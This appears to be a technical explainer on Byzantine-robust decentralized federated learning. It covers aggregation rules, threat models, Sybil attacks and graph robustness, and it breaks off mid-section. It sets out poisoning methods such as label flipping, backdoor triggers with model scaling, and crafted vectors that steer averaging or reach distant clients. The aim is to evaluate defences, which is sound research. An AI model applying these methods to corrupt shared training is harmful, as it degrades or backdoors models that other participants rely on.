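# Threat models for Byzantine-robust decentralized federated learning when clients know neither the attacker's strategy nor the communication graph

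## How decentralized federated learning works and how it is attacked

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners. Google introduced it in 2017, and its best-known use is in Google's phone keyboard, Gboard. The model that suggests the next word needs text from a great many users, and privacy rules make it hard to collect that text in one place. *A Survey on Decentralized Federated Learning* (Gabrielli, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, which runs in rounds under a central server. The server picks some clients, such as phones or hospitals, and sends them the current model's parameters, a long list of numbers. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns the changed parameters. The server combines them, by default with an average called FedAvg, and starts the next round.

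The server is also a weak point. Training stops if it crashes, its network link must carry every client's traffic, and all clients must trust it, because it receives everyone's parameters and could alter the model it sends back. Decentralized federated learning (DFL) has no server. Clients send their models directly to one another over a communication graph, in which each node is a client and each edge joins two clients, called neighbours, that exchange models.

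### One training round

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, divide the round into two steps, which all clients carry out in parallel. In the first, client i trains its current model locally: it draws a small batch of its own data, computes the direction in which the parameters should move to reduce the error, moves them a little that way, and repeats. It then sends the resulting model w_i to all its neighbours and receives theirs. In the second step it combines what it has:

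$$w_i^{\text{new}} = \alpha\, w_i + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{AGG}\{w_j : j \text{ is a neighbour of } i\}$$

AGG is the aggregation rule, which combines the neighbours' models into one. The self-weight α, between 0 and 1, is the share that the client gives to its own model. At α = 1, the client ignores its neighbours and trains alone. Fang and colleagues mostly use 0.5. Some DFL systems instead include the client's own model among the inputs of AGG and have no separate α. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, this raised the error of one robust rule from 0.10 to 0.18 with no attacker present.

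Their main test bed has 20 clients, each with ten neighbours, that learn to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. With plain averaging and no attacker, the worst-off client ends with a test error of 0.10, close to the 0.09 that FedAvg reaches through a server. Removing the server therefore raises the error only slightly when there is no attack. Clients that train alone end at 0.29, so a client whose error ends above that under attack would have done better not to take part.

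Removing the server changes three things for a defender. First, each client finishes with its own model instead of sharing a global one, so some models may be good while others are ruined. Second, each client has few models to compare when it aggregates. A server can compare submissions from hundreds of clients, whereas a client in a ring-shaped graph receives only two. Connecting every client to every other would let each compare all the models, but Gabrielli and colleagues point out that the number of messages then grows with the square of the number of clients, which is prohibitive in a large network. Third, clients send each other parameters that previously only the server could read, so a malicious client can read its neighbours' models.

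The clients' data are usually also non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). For example, people keep different words and photographs on their phones, and hospitals treat different populations of patients. Local training then pulls each model towards its owner's data and away from the other models, an effect called client drift. To imitate non-IID data with MNIST, Fang and colleagues split the clients into ten groups, one for each digit, and sent each training image to its own digit's group with probability 0.8 and to each of the other nine groups with probability 0.2/9. About four fifths of a client's images therefore show the same digit. These differences between clients are the basic difficulty in detecting an attacker, because an unusual model may come from a malicious neighbour or from an honest one with unusual data.

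### Malicious clients and what they send

Researchers on robust training borrow the word Byzantine from distributed computing, where it describes a machine that may behave in any way. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, let such machines send arbitrary messages, know the whole system and collude. Byzantine behaviour need not be malicious, and Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, mention stalled processes and skewed data samples as everyday causes. The broad definition is attractive because a defence that holds against every possible message also holds against accidents. A malicious client has more freedom in DFL than in a system with a server, because it has several recipients and can send each of them a different model.

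Attacks on training are called poisoning attacks, and there are two kinds. In data poisoning, the malicious client corrupts its training data and then trains as the protocol prescribes. A label-flipping attack, for instance, labels images of the digit 3 as 5. In model poisoning, the client directly chooses the parameters it sends, without having to train a model. The simplest attackers send random noise, while more careful ones compute the parameter vector that will most distort the output of a particular aggregation rule.

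Data poisoning can be mild or severe, depending on how the attacker changes the training data. In Fang and colleagues' MNIST test, label flipping left the error at 0.10 under plain averaging. Replacing the features of the malicious clients' training examples with random numbers of very large variance raised it to 0.90, which is no better than guessing among ten digits.

Attackers also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack aims to lower the model's accuracy in general, while a targeted attack aims to change its output on particular inputs. The most common targeted attack is the backdoor, which is meant to make the model give a label of the attacker's choosing whenever an input carries a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, and behave normally otherwise. In the version that Fang and colleagues ran, malicious clients added the trigger to copies of their training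 data, gave the copies the target label, and trained on both the originals and the copies. They then multiplied the resulting model by the total number of clients before sending it, so that it would outweigh the other models.

A backdoor is measured by its attack success rate, the share of triggered test inputs that receive the attacker's label. This rate should be reported with the ordinary test error, because either figure alone can mislead. Against plain averaging on MNIST, the backdoor reached a success rate of 1.00 with a test error of 0.90. Those figures would fit a model that gives every input the target label, which is a failure any user would notice rather than a hidden backdoor. Against FLTrust, a rule that discards models pointing away from the client's own and rescales the others to its length, the success rate was 0.73 while the test error stayed at 0.10. The backdoor worked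 as intended in that case, since someone who checked only accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

### How far one malicious neighbour reaches

Plain averaging fails against a single attacker. Suppose a model has one parameter and a client averages the values it receives from five neighbours. Four are benign and send 0.7, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which sum to 4.0. The fifth is malicious and wants the average to be −5. It sends −29, since (4 − 29)/5 = −5. It could make the average −5,000 by sending −25,004 instead.

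The self-weight α reduces the attack's effect but doesn't stop it. If the client's own model is 1.0 and α is 0.5, an average of −5 gives a new model of 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. An attacker who knows α can compensate by sending a more extreme value. To make the new model −5, the malicious neighbour sends −59, which brings the average to −11. Only α = 1 blocks the attack completely, but the client then gets nothing from its benign neighbours either.

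Blanchard and colleagues prove the general statement for a server. Take any rule of the form λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ, where the V's are the vectors that the n participants send and the λ's are fixed non-zero weights. A single Byzantine participant can make the output equal any vector U by sending

$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_n}V_i$$

The sum cancels everyone else's contribution, and the first term replaces it with U. The only choice of weights that prevents this gives the malicious participant a weight of zero, which requires knowing who it is. The attacker needs the other vectors to hit U exactly, but it needs almost no information to do damage. In the MNIST test, with 4 of the 20 clients malicious, vectors of pure Gaussian noise raised the error of plain averaging from 0.10 to 0.90.

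The damage then spreads through the graph. For example, four clients are connected in a line, A–B–C–D, and A is malicious. The three benign clients start with the value 0, α is 0.5, every client uses plain averaging, and local training changes nothing. A sends 10 in every round.

| After round | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.53 | 1.25 | 0.31 |

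Having only benign neighbours does not by itself protect a node, because a malicious value moves one edge per round. D's only neighbour, C, is benign and follows the protocol, but D's model is still off by the third round. *Federated Learning* (2025) describes the same effect in a chain of three nodes, where an attacker poisons the first node's data, the second node is affected one step later, and the third a step after that. The paper also notes that in a connected graph the influence can reach every node within a number of steps proportional to the diameter, the largest distance between any two nodes.

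How strongly one client's model affects another depends on the averaging weights between them. *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Gabrielli and Tolomei, 2026) collects these weights in a matrix W, whose entry in row i and column k is the weight that client i gives to the model of client k. The same entry of W^t is the weight with which k's model reaches i over exactly t rounds. In the line above, B gives A a weight of 0.25, C gives B 0.25, and D gives C 0.5. The product is about 0.031, and multiplying it by 10 gives the 0.31 in the last cell. If nothing counteracted this, all three benign clients would eventually drift towards 10. In real training, however, each benign client trains on its own clean data again every round, which may remove a weak disturbance. When Gabrielli and Tolomei planted a backdoor at one node of a ring, its effect reached only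 some hops from the source. In federated learning with a server, distance from the attacker doesn't matter, because whatever the server fails to filter reaches every client in the same round.

### Four aggregation rules

The most common alternatives to averaging were first developed for servers. Yin and colleagues analyse the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, and Blanchard and colleagues introduced Krum. In DFL, each client applies the rule to its neighbours' models. The table shows what each rule gives for the same five inputs as before, with the malicious neighbour sending −59.

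| Rule | What the client computes | Result | Needs the number of malicious inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | The mean of all received models | −11 | No |
| Coordinate-wise median | The middle value, for each parameter separately | 1.0 | No |
| Trimmed mean | For each parameter, the mean after dropping equally many of the largest and smallest values (here one of each) | 0.93 | Yes, to set how many to drop |
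| Krum | The one received model that lies closest to its nearest fellows | 1.1 | Yes, to set how many fellows count |

Krum scores each model by summing its squared distances to the n − f − 2 models nearest to it, where n is the number of inputs and f the number of malicious ones, and selects the model with the lowest score. Blanchard and colleagues prove a guarantee for Krum that requires n to exceed 2f + 2, so with one malicious input it needs at least five inputs in total.

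All three robust rules ignore the −59, but an attacker can send less extreme values. As long as malicious inputs are in the minority, the median lies within the range of the benign values, but it can still have the wrong sign. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with gradients, the vectors that give the direction of a training step. Three correct workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two Byzantine workers send −4 and −2. The median of the five is −0.1, so the training step goes the wrong way even though a correct worker sent that value.

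Small neighbourhoods further weaken median and trimmed-mean aggregation. On a ring, a client has two inputs, so their median is the same as their average, and a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values has nothing left to average. Consistent with this, Fang and colleagues found that median and plain averaging had nearly identical errors on a 20-client ring under every attack, about 0.90 in most of them.

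Non-IID data make these rules less accurate even without an attack. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, when every client was benign but had training data for only three digits, the error rate of averaging stayed at 0.10, while that of the trimmed mean rose to 0.17, Krum to 0.46 and the median to 0.56. This is probably because rules designed to exclude outlying values also exclude updates from the only neighbour with training data for a given digit.

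The trimmed mean and Krum require the number of malicious clients as an input. A server needs one such number for the whole system, but in DFL each client needs its own number for its neighbours. If 4 of 20 clients are malicious and each client has ten neighbours, one benign client may have four malicious neighbours and another none. In their comparison, Fang and colleagues gave both rules each client's true fraction of malicious neighbours. Benign clients do not have this information in the threat model for which the same paper designs its own rule, BALANCE.

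## Stating what the attacker and the clients know

A threat model states what the attacker controls and knows, and what information and abilities the defenders have. Nobody can judge a defence without one, because a rule that stops an attacker who doesn't know it may fail against one who does. Fang and colleagues deliberately favour the attacker in their threat model. The attacker may know everything, while a benign client knows little beyond its own neighbourhood.

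### What the attacker knows and can do

The attacker controls some of the clients. These clients may poison their training data or directly choose the models they send, and each can send a different model to each neighbour. The attacker knows the clients' training data, the aggregation rule, the self-weight α and the communication graph. In the paper's strongest experiment, the attacker also has the benign clients' current models, which this list omits, so "full knowledge" should be read as including them.

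Knowing the graph lets an attacker aim at distant clients. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent*, work this out for plain averaging, where a client gives equal weight to itself and each neighbour. To shift the model of a client τ edges away by a vector v, the malicious client adds the following to the model it sends:

$$v \prod_{s=1}^{\tau} (|N_s| + 1)$$

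Here |N_s| is the number of neighbours of the s-th client on the path, and the formula assumes that only one path leads to the target. If every client has ten neighbours, moving a direct neighbour by v takes a shift of 11v, and moving a client two edges away by v takes a shift of 121v. An attacker who didn't know the graph would have to guess this factor.

A threat model states what the attacker knows separately from what it can do. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2020) calls its attacker "omniscient but not omnipotent", and that description also fits the attacker here. The attacker cannot change the graph, so it cannot give a malicious client a new neighbour or cut the edge between two benign clients. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He,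 Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) states two more limits that Fang and colleagues leave implicit: malicious clients cannot alter a benign client's state or tamper with messages between two benign neighbours. Without these limits, no aggregation rule could help, because the attacker could overwrite the rule's result.

Whether an attacker can send different models to different neighbours is also a choice in the threat model. One of El-Mhamdi and colleagues' algorithms prevents this with reliable broadcast, a protocol that makes each malicious node commit to a single vector for all recipients. The protocol takes many extra messages, and their version relies on every node being able to reach every other.

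### What a benign client does not know

A benign client does not know the attacker's strategy, the communication graph, the total number of malicious clients, or how many of its neighbours are malicious. Each of these unknowns rules out a different kind of defence.

Clients that do not know the attacker's strategy cannot rely on a filter built for a known attack. A limit on the length of a received vector, for example, stops an attacker who sends huge values but not one who reverses the direction of an ordinary update. Guo and colleagues point out a similar weakness in defences that score clients on their past behaviour, since a malicious client can behave well until the last few rounds. Their own rule, UBAR, keeps received models that do well on the client's own data. El-Mhamdi and colleagues object that this assumes malicious models have a high loss (a large training error). An attacker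 could craft a model that does well on one client's data and badly on everyone else's.

A client that doesn't know the communication graph cannot check which clients its neighbours are connected to. A proof by He and colleagues shows how harmful this can be. Suppose clients form two groups, A and B, and each client exchanges values with everyone else in its group. One edge connects the two groups, and a single malicious client has an edge to each group. All clients in A hold the value 0, and the benign clients want to find the average over both groups.

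In one case, B's clients also hold 0, so the true average is 0, and the malicious client imitates a group whose members hold 1. In the other case, B's clients hold 1, so the true average is 0.5, and the malicious client imitates a group whose members hold 0. Both cases look the same to group A, because one edge appears to lead to a group of zeros and another to a group of ones. Any answer A gives will therefore be off by at least 0.25 in one of the two cases. If A's clients knew the graph, they would know that only one of those edges leads to a group.

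Clients can compute some useful quantities without knowing the whole communication graph. The Metropolis–Hastings weights that He and colleagues use depend only on the degrees of two neighbouring clients, where a client's degree d is its number of neighbours. Client i gives client j the weight 1/(max(d_i, d_j) + 1). A malicious client can lie about its degree, but it gains little. For example, a client with ten neighbours should give a malicious client with 19 neighbours a weight of 1/20. By reporting ten or fewer, the malicious client can raise this to 1/11 at most.

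The total number of malicious clients is easy to confuse with the number among a client's neighbours. If a client with ten neighbours knows that the network contains four malicious clients, it also knows that at most four of its neighbours are malicious. It could then run a trimmed mean that drops the four largest and four smallest values. A threat model that reveals the total can therefore give clients a usable bound even if it hides the local number. In a network of 10,000 clients with 2,000 malicious ones, however, the total does not limit how many of a client's ten neighbours could be malicious. If clients know neither number, they cannot use Krum, the trimmed mean or UBAR in their usual forms.

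A convergence proof can assume a fact that no client knows. Fang and colleagues' theorems, for example, assume that the benign subgraph is connected, but clients don't have to verify this or supply it to the aggregation rule. When reading a paper, it helps to distinguish the rule's inputs from the assumptions in its proof.

### What a benign client does know

The statement of ignorance still leaves a client with a fair amount of information:

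- its own training data, and its own model before and after local training;
- the list of its neighbours, and therefore how many it has;
- the model that each neighbour sent in this round, along with anything it kept from earlier rounds;
- the aggregation rule and its shared parameters, which for BALANCE are α and two numbers, γ and κ, that govern how far a received model may lie from the client's own;
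- the current round t and the total number of rounds T, because BALANCE's limit tightens as t/T grows.

Somebody has to give clients the last two items before training starts. In Fang and colleagues' default test, all clients also begin with the same initial model, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues' algorithm needs a common random seed. Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022), in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, observe that the standard averaging protocol does not specify how users agree on such matters or pick their neighbours. Like most of the literature, they assume an honest set-up. DFL therefore still depends on trust during set-up, even though it has no trusted server during training. A dishonest organiser could set γ so high that every model passes.

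Shared parameters can also give clients information they are assumed not to have. If a designer tests many values of γ against one attack and keeps the best, the clients start with a hint about the attacker's strategy. This is less of a concern for Fang and colleagues, who used γ = 0.3 and κ = 1 on all five of their datasets.

### What other rules require a client to know

Fang and colleagues compare BALANCE with three earlier DFL rules and mark whether each needs the malicious ratio c_i and whether it needs a complete graph, in which every client is a neighbour of every other. When checked against the original papers, one of their marks is wrong and another needs a qualification.

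UBAR needs a value for c_i, the malicious share of a client's neighbours. In its first stage, a client keeps the fraction ρ_i = 1 − c_i of its neighbours whose models are closest to its own. Guo and colleagues suggest that clients assess the threat around them before training. A client that cannot do so may assume that only one neighbour is benign and set ρ_i to 1/|N_i|. With ten neighbours, it would then discard nine models before the second stage. This avoids overestimating the number of benign neighbours, provided there is at least one, but can discard useful models. In Guo and colleagues' attack experiments, every client used ρ_i = 0.4 while the malicious share of the network was 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, so a cautious guess was enough there. Fang and colleagues instead gave UBAR each client's true ratio.

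Fang and colleagues wrongly mark UBAR as needing a complete graph. Guo and colleagues assume only that some path connects any two benign clients, and they tested networks in which any two nodes had a probability of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 of being neighbours. The mix-up may have arisen because Guo and colleagues call the benign subgraph "fully connected".

The marks for LEARN, El-Mhamdi and colleagues' algorithm, are right. Every node sends its vectors to all the others, and the rule uses f, the number of malicious nodes in the whole network. In a complete graph, this is also the number among each benign client's neighbours. The two versions for networks without time limits on messages require n ≥ 6f + 1 and n ≥ 3f + 1 nodes, so with four malicious nodes they need at least 25 and 13 nodes in total. A network of 20 could use only the second version, and only if each client can reach all 19 others.

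Fang and colleagues' comparison needs qualifying for self-centred clipping, which its inventors now call ClippedGossip. Under this rule, a client pulls each received model towards its own until the two are within a radius τ. Fang and colleagues correctly say that the rule requires a connected benign subgraph but not a complete graph. They also say that it needs no knowledge of c_i, which is true if τ is a constant, as in some of He and colleagues' experiments. But the method He and colleagues recommend for choosing τ uses δ_max, the largest total weight that any benign client gives to malicious neighbours, which is close to a malicious ratio. For example, if four of a client's ten neighbours are malicious and each weight is 1/11, the client gives them a total weight of 4/11, or about 0.36.

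How much this matters depends on how sensitive the rule is to τ, and the sources disagree about that. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) describes He and colleagues' threshold as an "oracle" rule and treats the dependence as a major problem because the threshold is very sensitive. He and colleagues found similar accuracy with constant radii from 0.1 to 10, but only under three attacks taken from server-based learning, so the result may not hold for attacks that exploit the graph. Fang and colleagues describe a different version of the rule, in which a client shrinks any received model that is longer than its own. That version has no radius to set, which would explain their mark.

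| | UBAR | LEARN | Self-centred clipping | BALANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number the client needs | Benign share of its neighbours, or a cautious guess | Malicious nodes in the whole network | None for a constant radius; δ_max for the recommended one | None |
| Graph assumed | Connected benign subgraph | Complete | Connected benign subgraph | Connected benign subgraph, for the theorems |
| Data assumed | IID | May differ between clients | May differ between clients | IID for the theorems, mostly non-IID in the tests |
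| Timing | Common rounds | Messages may arrive arbitrarily late | Common rounds | Common rounds, with occasional dropouts |

### Why assume an attacker who knows everything

A real attacker is unlikely to hold the private data of every benign client, but the assumption is useful because an attacker who knows more can carry out any attack available to one who knows less. A defence that withstands every attack by the better-informed attacker therefore also withstands every attack by the less-informed one, but the converse does not always hold.

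Much of this knowledge is also easy to obtain. Malicious clients take part in the same protocol as everyone else, so they know the aggregation rule and its shared parameters, and they receive their neighbours' models in every round. In a network of 20 clients with ten neighbours each, four malicious clients have between 28 and 40 edges to the 16 benign ones, depending on how many edges they share with each other. By pooling what they receive, they could often see most of the benign models directly. Training data are harder to get, but Pasquini and colleagues show that a participant who only follows the protocol and studies the incoming models can reconstruct some training examples from other users.

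However, this assumption may be too pessimistic. A defence built for the worst attacker may reject honest models that it could have used, so a designer may reasonably want to assume that the attacker knows less. The designer would then need a mechanism that keeps the information from the attacker and a test in which the attacker estimates whatever it lacks. For instance, claiming that the attacker sees only its neighbours' models would require encrypted links and a reason why malicious clients cannot share what they receive.

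Secrecy protects against some attacks more than others. In "a little is enough", an attack that He and colleagues include in their tests, malicious clients send the mean of the benign models shifted by a small multiple of their standard deviation. Estimates of the mean and standard deviation are enough for this attack, so hiding a few models may change little. He and colleagues' own Dissensus attack uses the current models of the target's other benign neighbours, which a malicious client receives only from those that are also its own neighbours. To hide the graph, clients would have to keep their neighbour lists private, and perhaps also their degrees, which they must disclose to use Metropolis–Hastings weights. A secret aggregation rule is the hardest assumption to justify, because every participant needs the rule to take part.

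Assuming that the attacker has full knowledge means little if the attacks tested don't use that knowledge. An attacker who sends Gaussian noise uses none of it, so surviving that attack is no evidence that a defense can withstand the attacker in the threat model.

### What the statement leaves open

The most serious gap concerns identities. In a Sybil attack, one person joins the network as many clients. Fang and colleagues implicitly exclude this by fixing the graph, but a deployed system has to enforce the exclusion. Suppose a benign client has ten neighbours, one of them malicious, and accepts ten new ones that all belong to the same attacker. Its malicious ratio rises from 1/10 to 11/20, but the client sees only that its neighbour list has grown. Pasquini and colleagues note that DFL protocols tend to let users choose their neighbours, and that research on fixed graphs offers little guidance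 on how to enforce a fixed graph.

He and colleagues set Sybil attacks aside as a separate problem, whose decentralized solutions sometimes rely on blockchains or on proof of personhood, a check that each account belongs to a different human being. El-Mhamdi and colleagues instead assume that honest nodes can authenticate the source of each message, and count this as protection against Sybil attacks. Authentication is only part of the protection, because it can establish that a message came from account 17 but not that accounts 17 and 18 have different owners. A threat model must therefore also specify who may open an account. A group of hospitals can work from a membership list, but a phone app with open registration has no such list.

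Links between clients need authentication. Fang et al. let a malicious client send models only to its neighbours, which assumes that clients can tell who sent each model. He et al. consider digital signatures that everyone can check, but object that these need a globally known identifier for each worker and a number of messages that grows with the square of the network's size. A separate key for each link would be enough for a client to recognise its ten neighbours, but it would not expose a malicious client that sends different models to different neighbours.

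The threat model probably already includes collusion, since Fang and colleagues describe one attacker who controls all the malicious clients. Stating it explicitly is still useful because some aggregation rules are especially vulnerable to it. Krum, for example, favours models that are close to others, and colluding neighbours can exploit this by sending nearly identical models.

When the attacker can delay messages, a client needs to know how many of its neighbours are malicious to decide how long to wait for their models. In El-Mhamdi and colleagues' model, the attacker can delay honest messages for as long as it likes, though not forever. A client then can't wait for all its neighbours, since a malicious one may never send anything. Suppose that four of its ten neighbours are malicious and it waits for six models. If the attacker delays four of the six benign models and sends its own four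 promptly, four of the six that arrive are malicious. For clients who don't know how many neighbours are malicious, common rounds with a deadline are the more natural assumption. Fang and colleagues work with common rounds and allow clients to disconnect because of Internet trouble, but they do not discuss disconnections caused by the attacker, who could in effect change the graph by jamming links.

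Fang and colleagues also do not say whether the attacker chooses where its clients are placed or only knows their placement, or whether the same clients stay malicious throughout training.

Finally, they declare privacy attacks out of scope. Malicious clients could carry out these attacks too, since they can read their neighbours' models. Pasquini and colleagues found that a passive participant in decentralized learning could tell whether a given example was in the training set more accurately than one in the server-based system. Adding privacy to the threat model would also restrict the choice of defence. If clients could see only the sum of their neighbours' models, none of the four rules above would work, because they all examine the received models separately.

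### A threat-model sheet for 20 clients

The sheet below applies the model to Fang and colleagues' default test. Entries marked "stated" come from their threat model or experimental set-up. Entries marked "added" are assumptions that fill the gaps. They suit a closed group of known organisations, and an open network would need different ones. The number four is on the sheet because the tester knows it, but no benign client may use it.

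| Item | Entry | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 20 clients with ten neighbours each, so 100 edges; the graph stays fixed | Stated |
| Attacker controls | Four clients | Stated |
| Duration of control | The same four from the first round to the last | Added |
| Attacker's goal | Raise the test error of benign clients, or plant a backdoor in their models | Stated |
| Attacker knows | All training data and current models, the aggregation rule, α and the graph | Stated |
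| Rule's other parameters | The attacker knows these too, including γ, κ and T for BALANCE | Added |
| Attacker can | Poison data, send any model, and send different models to different neighbours | Stated |
| Collusion | The four malicious clients share all information and coordinate what they send | Added |
| Attacker cannot | Change the graph | Stated |
| Further limits | The attacker cannot alter benign clients' software or the messages between them | Added |
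| A benign client knows | Its own data and model, its ten neighbours and their current models, the rule and its parameters, t and T | Stated or implied |
| A benign client does not know | The attack, any edge beyond its own, the total of four, or how many of its ten neighbours are malicious (between none and four) | Stated |
| Set-up | An honest organiser distributes the rule, the parameters and the common initial model | Added |
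| Identities | One client per organisation, checked against a membership list; nobody joins during training | Added |
| Links | A client can verify which neighbour sent each model | Added |
| Timing | Common rounds with a deadline; the attacker sees the benign models before it sends its own, but cannot delay anyone's messages | Added |
| Placement | The tester chooses and reports it; benign clients never learn it | Added |
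| Benign subgraph | Connected for every placement: splitting the 16 benign clients would take at least 46 edges to malicious clients, which have at most 40 | Added |
| Privacy | Out of scope | Stated |

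## Reasoning about the number of malicious neighbours when nobody knows it

A benign client has to guess how many of its neighbours are malicious before it can use the trimmed mean, Krum or UBAR. It might start from a figure for the whole network, if somebody supplied one before training, but that figure is a poor guide to any one client's neighbours.

### Limits on the whole network and on each neighbourhood

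Research on resilient consensus treats the two kinds of limit separately. In a consensus problem, every node starts with a number, and the benign nodes try to settle on a common value by repeatedly averaging with their neighbours. This resembles DFL without local training. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, define three ways to limit the malicious nodes:

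- F-total: the network contains at most F malicious nodes.
- F-local: every benign node has at most F malicious neighbours.
- f-fraction local: malicious nodes make up at most a fraction f of any benign node's neighbours.

The default test of Fang and colleagues has four malicious clients among 20, so it is 4-total and therefore also 4-local. An F-local limit, however, doesn't cap the network's total, because many malicious nodes may have no benign neighbours, as *Consensus of Multi-Agent Networks in the Presence of Adversaries* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2012) points out. The fractional limit caps the malicious ratio c_i. If some benign client in the default test has all four attackers as neighbours, this cap must be at least 0.4, twice the network-wide share.

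The 2013 paper analyses W-MSR (Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced), a relative of the trimmed mean that takes F as a parameter. Each node drops the F largest of the received values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It likewise drops the F smallest of those below its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F, then takes a weighted average of the remaining values and its own. For example, a node at 1.0 with F = 1 receives −59, 0.7, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. It drops −59 and 1.2, and with equal weights it moves to 0.95.

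If no benign node has more than F malicious neighbours, the benign values never leave the range in which they started, whatever the graph looks like. A value above every benign one survives the trimming only if at least F other neighbours sent values as high. Those neighbours would also have to be malicious, bringing the total to at least F + 1, which exceeds the assumed limit. Setting F too low removes this protection, while setting it too high may make nodes discard so many values that they never agree.

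LeBlanc and colleagues use a property called r-robustness to describe when nodes do agree. A graph is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of nodes, at least one group contains a node with r or more neighbours outside its own group. A well-connected graph can still have low r-robustness, as Zhang, Fata and Sundaram (2012) show in *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion*. Their example fits the default test: 20 clients are split into two groups of ten, with everyone connected within each group and each client given one neighbour in the other group. Every client then has ten neighbours, as in Fang and colleagues' graph, and disconnecting the network would require removing ten clients, yet the graph is only 1-robust.

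Suppose one group holds the value 0 and the other holds 1. In every round, a client running W-MSR with F = 1 discards the only value it receives from the other group. The groups never agree, although no client is malicious. An ordinary trimmed mean that drops one value at each end has the same effect. In DFL, the two halves would probably train much like two separate networks, which is a problem if only one half has pictures of the digit 7. Knowing that there are twenty clients with ten neighbours each is therefore not enough to tell whether a given guess is harmless.

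The exact conditions for agreement also depend on whether a malicious node can send different values to different neighbours. In the consensus papers, a node is "Byzantine" only if it can do this, and "malicious" if it sends every neighbour the same value. The malicious clients in Fang and colleagues' threat model are Byzantine in this sense. The slides *Toward Resilient Monitoring and Control of Distributed Cyber Physical Systems* set out the results for W-MSR side by side.

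| Limit | Attackers send everyone the same value | Attackers may send different values |
|---|---|---|
| F-total | Necessary and sufficient: the whole graph is (F+1, F+1)-robust | Necessary and sufficient: the benign subgraph is (F+1)-robust |
| F-local | Necessary: (F+1, F+1)-robust. Sufficient: (2F+1)-robust | Necessary and sufficient: the benign subgraph is (F+1)-robust |

A graph is (r, s)-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of nodes, either every node in one of the groups has at least r neighbours outside its own group, or at least s nodes across both groups do. With s = F + 1, the attacker cannot control all the nodes that bring in outside information. For F-local attackers, 2F-robustness is not always enough, since *Robustness of Information Diffusion Algorithms to Locally Bounded Adversaries* (2011) constructs, for every F, a 2F-robust network that fails.

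The right-hand column applies to DFL. With F = 0, the benign subgraph only has to be 1-robust, which is equivalent to being connected, the same condition that BALANCE's theorems require. With F = 4, it must be 5-robust. Guessing a larger F therefore requires a better-connected graph, in addition to discarding more models.

A benign client can't check any of this, because it sees only its own edges. A tester has the whole graph but may still struggle. Zhang and colleagues prove that deciding whether a graph is r-robust is coNP-complete for any r of 2 or more, so no known method is fast on every large graph. A direct check goes through about 1.7 billion pairs of groups for 20 nodes, which a computer can manage, but about 6 × 10¹⁸ for 40 nodes. *Determining r- and (r,s)-Robustness of Digraphs Using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2019) replaces the direct check with an optimisation problem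 that standard solvers can handle, but *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022) still calls the assessment computationally prohibitive in large networks.

Results for random graphs are more encouraging. Zhang and colleagues show that if each pair of nodes is joined with the same probability, r-robustness appears at the same density at which every node has at least r neighbours. An organiser who draws edges at random can therefore expect a fairly robust network without checking it. But the proof applies in the limit as the network grows, so it guarantees nothing for 20 clients. All of these results also concern agreement on a number. Local training keeps making clients' models diverge, so a graph that meets the condition may still give poor models.

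### From a network-wide share to one client's neighbours

Suppose the organiser tells every client that 20% of the network is malicious, which already departs from Fang and colleagues' threat model. A client with ten neighbours would naturally guess that two of them are malicious.

If the four malicious clients sit at random nodes, the number k among a given benign client's neighbours follows a hypergeometric distribution, the distribution for draws without replacement. The client's ten neighbours come from the other 19 clients, of whom four are malicious and 15 benign:

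$$P(k)=\frac{\binom{4}{k}\binom{15}{10-k}}{\binom{19}{10}}$$

| Malicious neighbours | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 3.3% | 21.7% | 41.8% | 27.9% | 5.4% |
| Chance that a guess of this size is high enough | 3.3% | 24.9% | 66.7% | 94.6% | 100% |

A benign client has 10 × 4/19, or about 2.1, malicious neighbours on average, but the chance of having three or more is 33%. A guess of two, based on the mean, is too low for about five of the 16 benign clients.

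A guess based on the average is even less safe for the network as a whole. The four malicious clients have 40 edge ends between them, and each edge that joins two of them uses up two. If there are at most three such edges, at least 34 edges lead to benign clients. Sixteen benign clients with two malicious neighbours each would account for only 32, so at least one must have three or more. Fang and colleagues judge a defence by its worst-off benign client, and such a guess does worst for that client.

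LeBlanc and colleagues' F-local limit is harder to meet when the graph changes over time, because it has to hold at every step. If clients drew new neighbours at random in every round, each would have a 33% chance per round of meeting three or more malicious ones. Within ten rounds, about 98% of benign clients would have done so at least once. These figures also assume that malicious clients are placed at random, and an attacker who chooses their positions can do better.

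### What a wrong guess costs

Some guesses about the number of malicious neighbours do more harm than others. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) works out the harm for a server that receives n models, f of them malicious, and sets its aggregation rule to withstand g malicious models.

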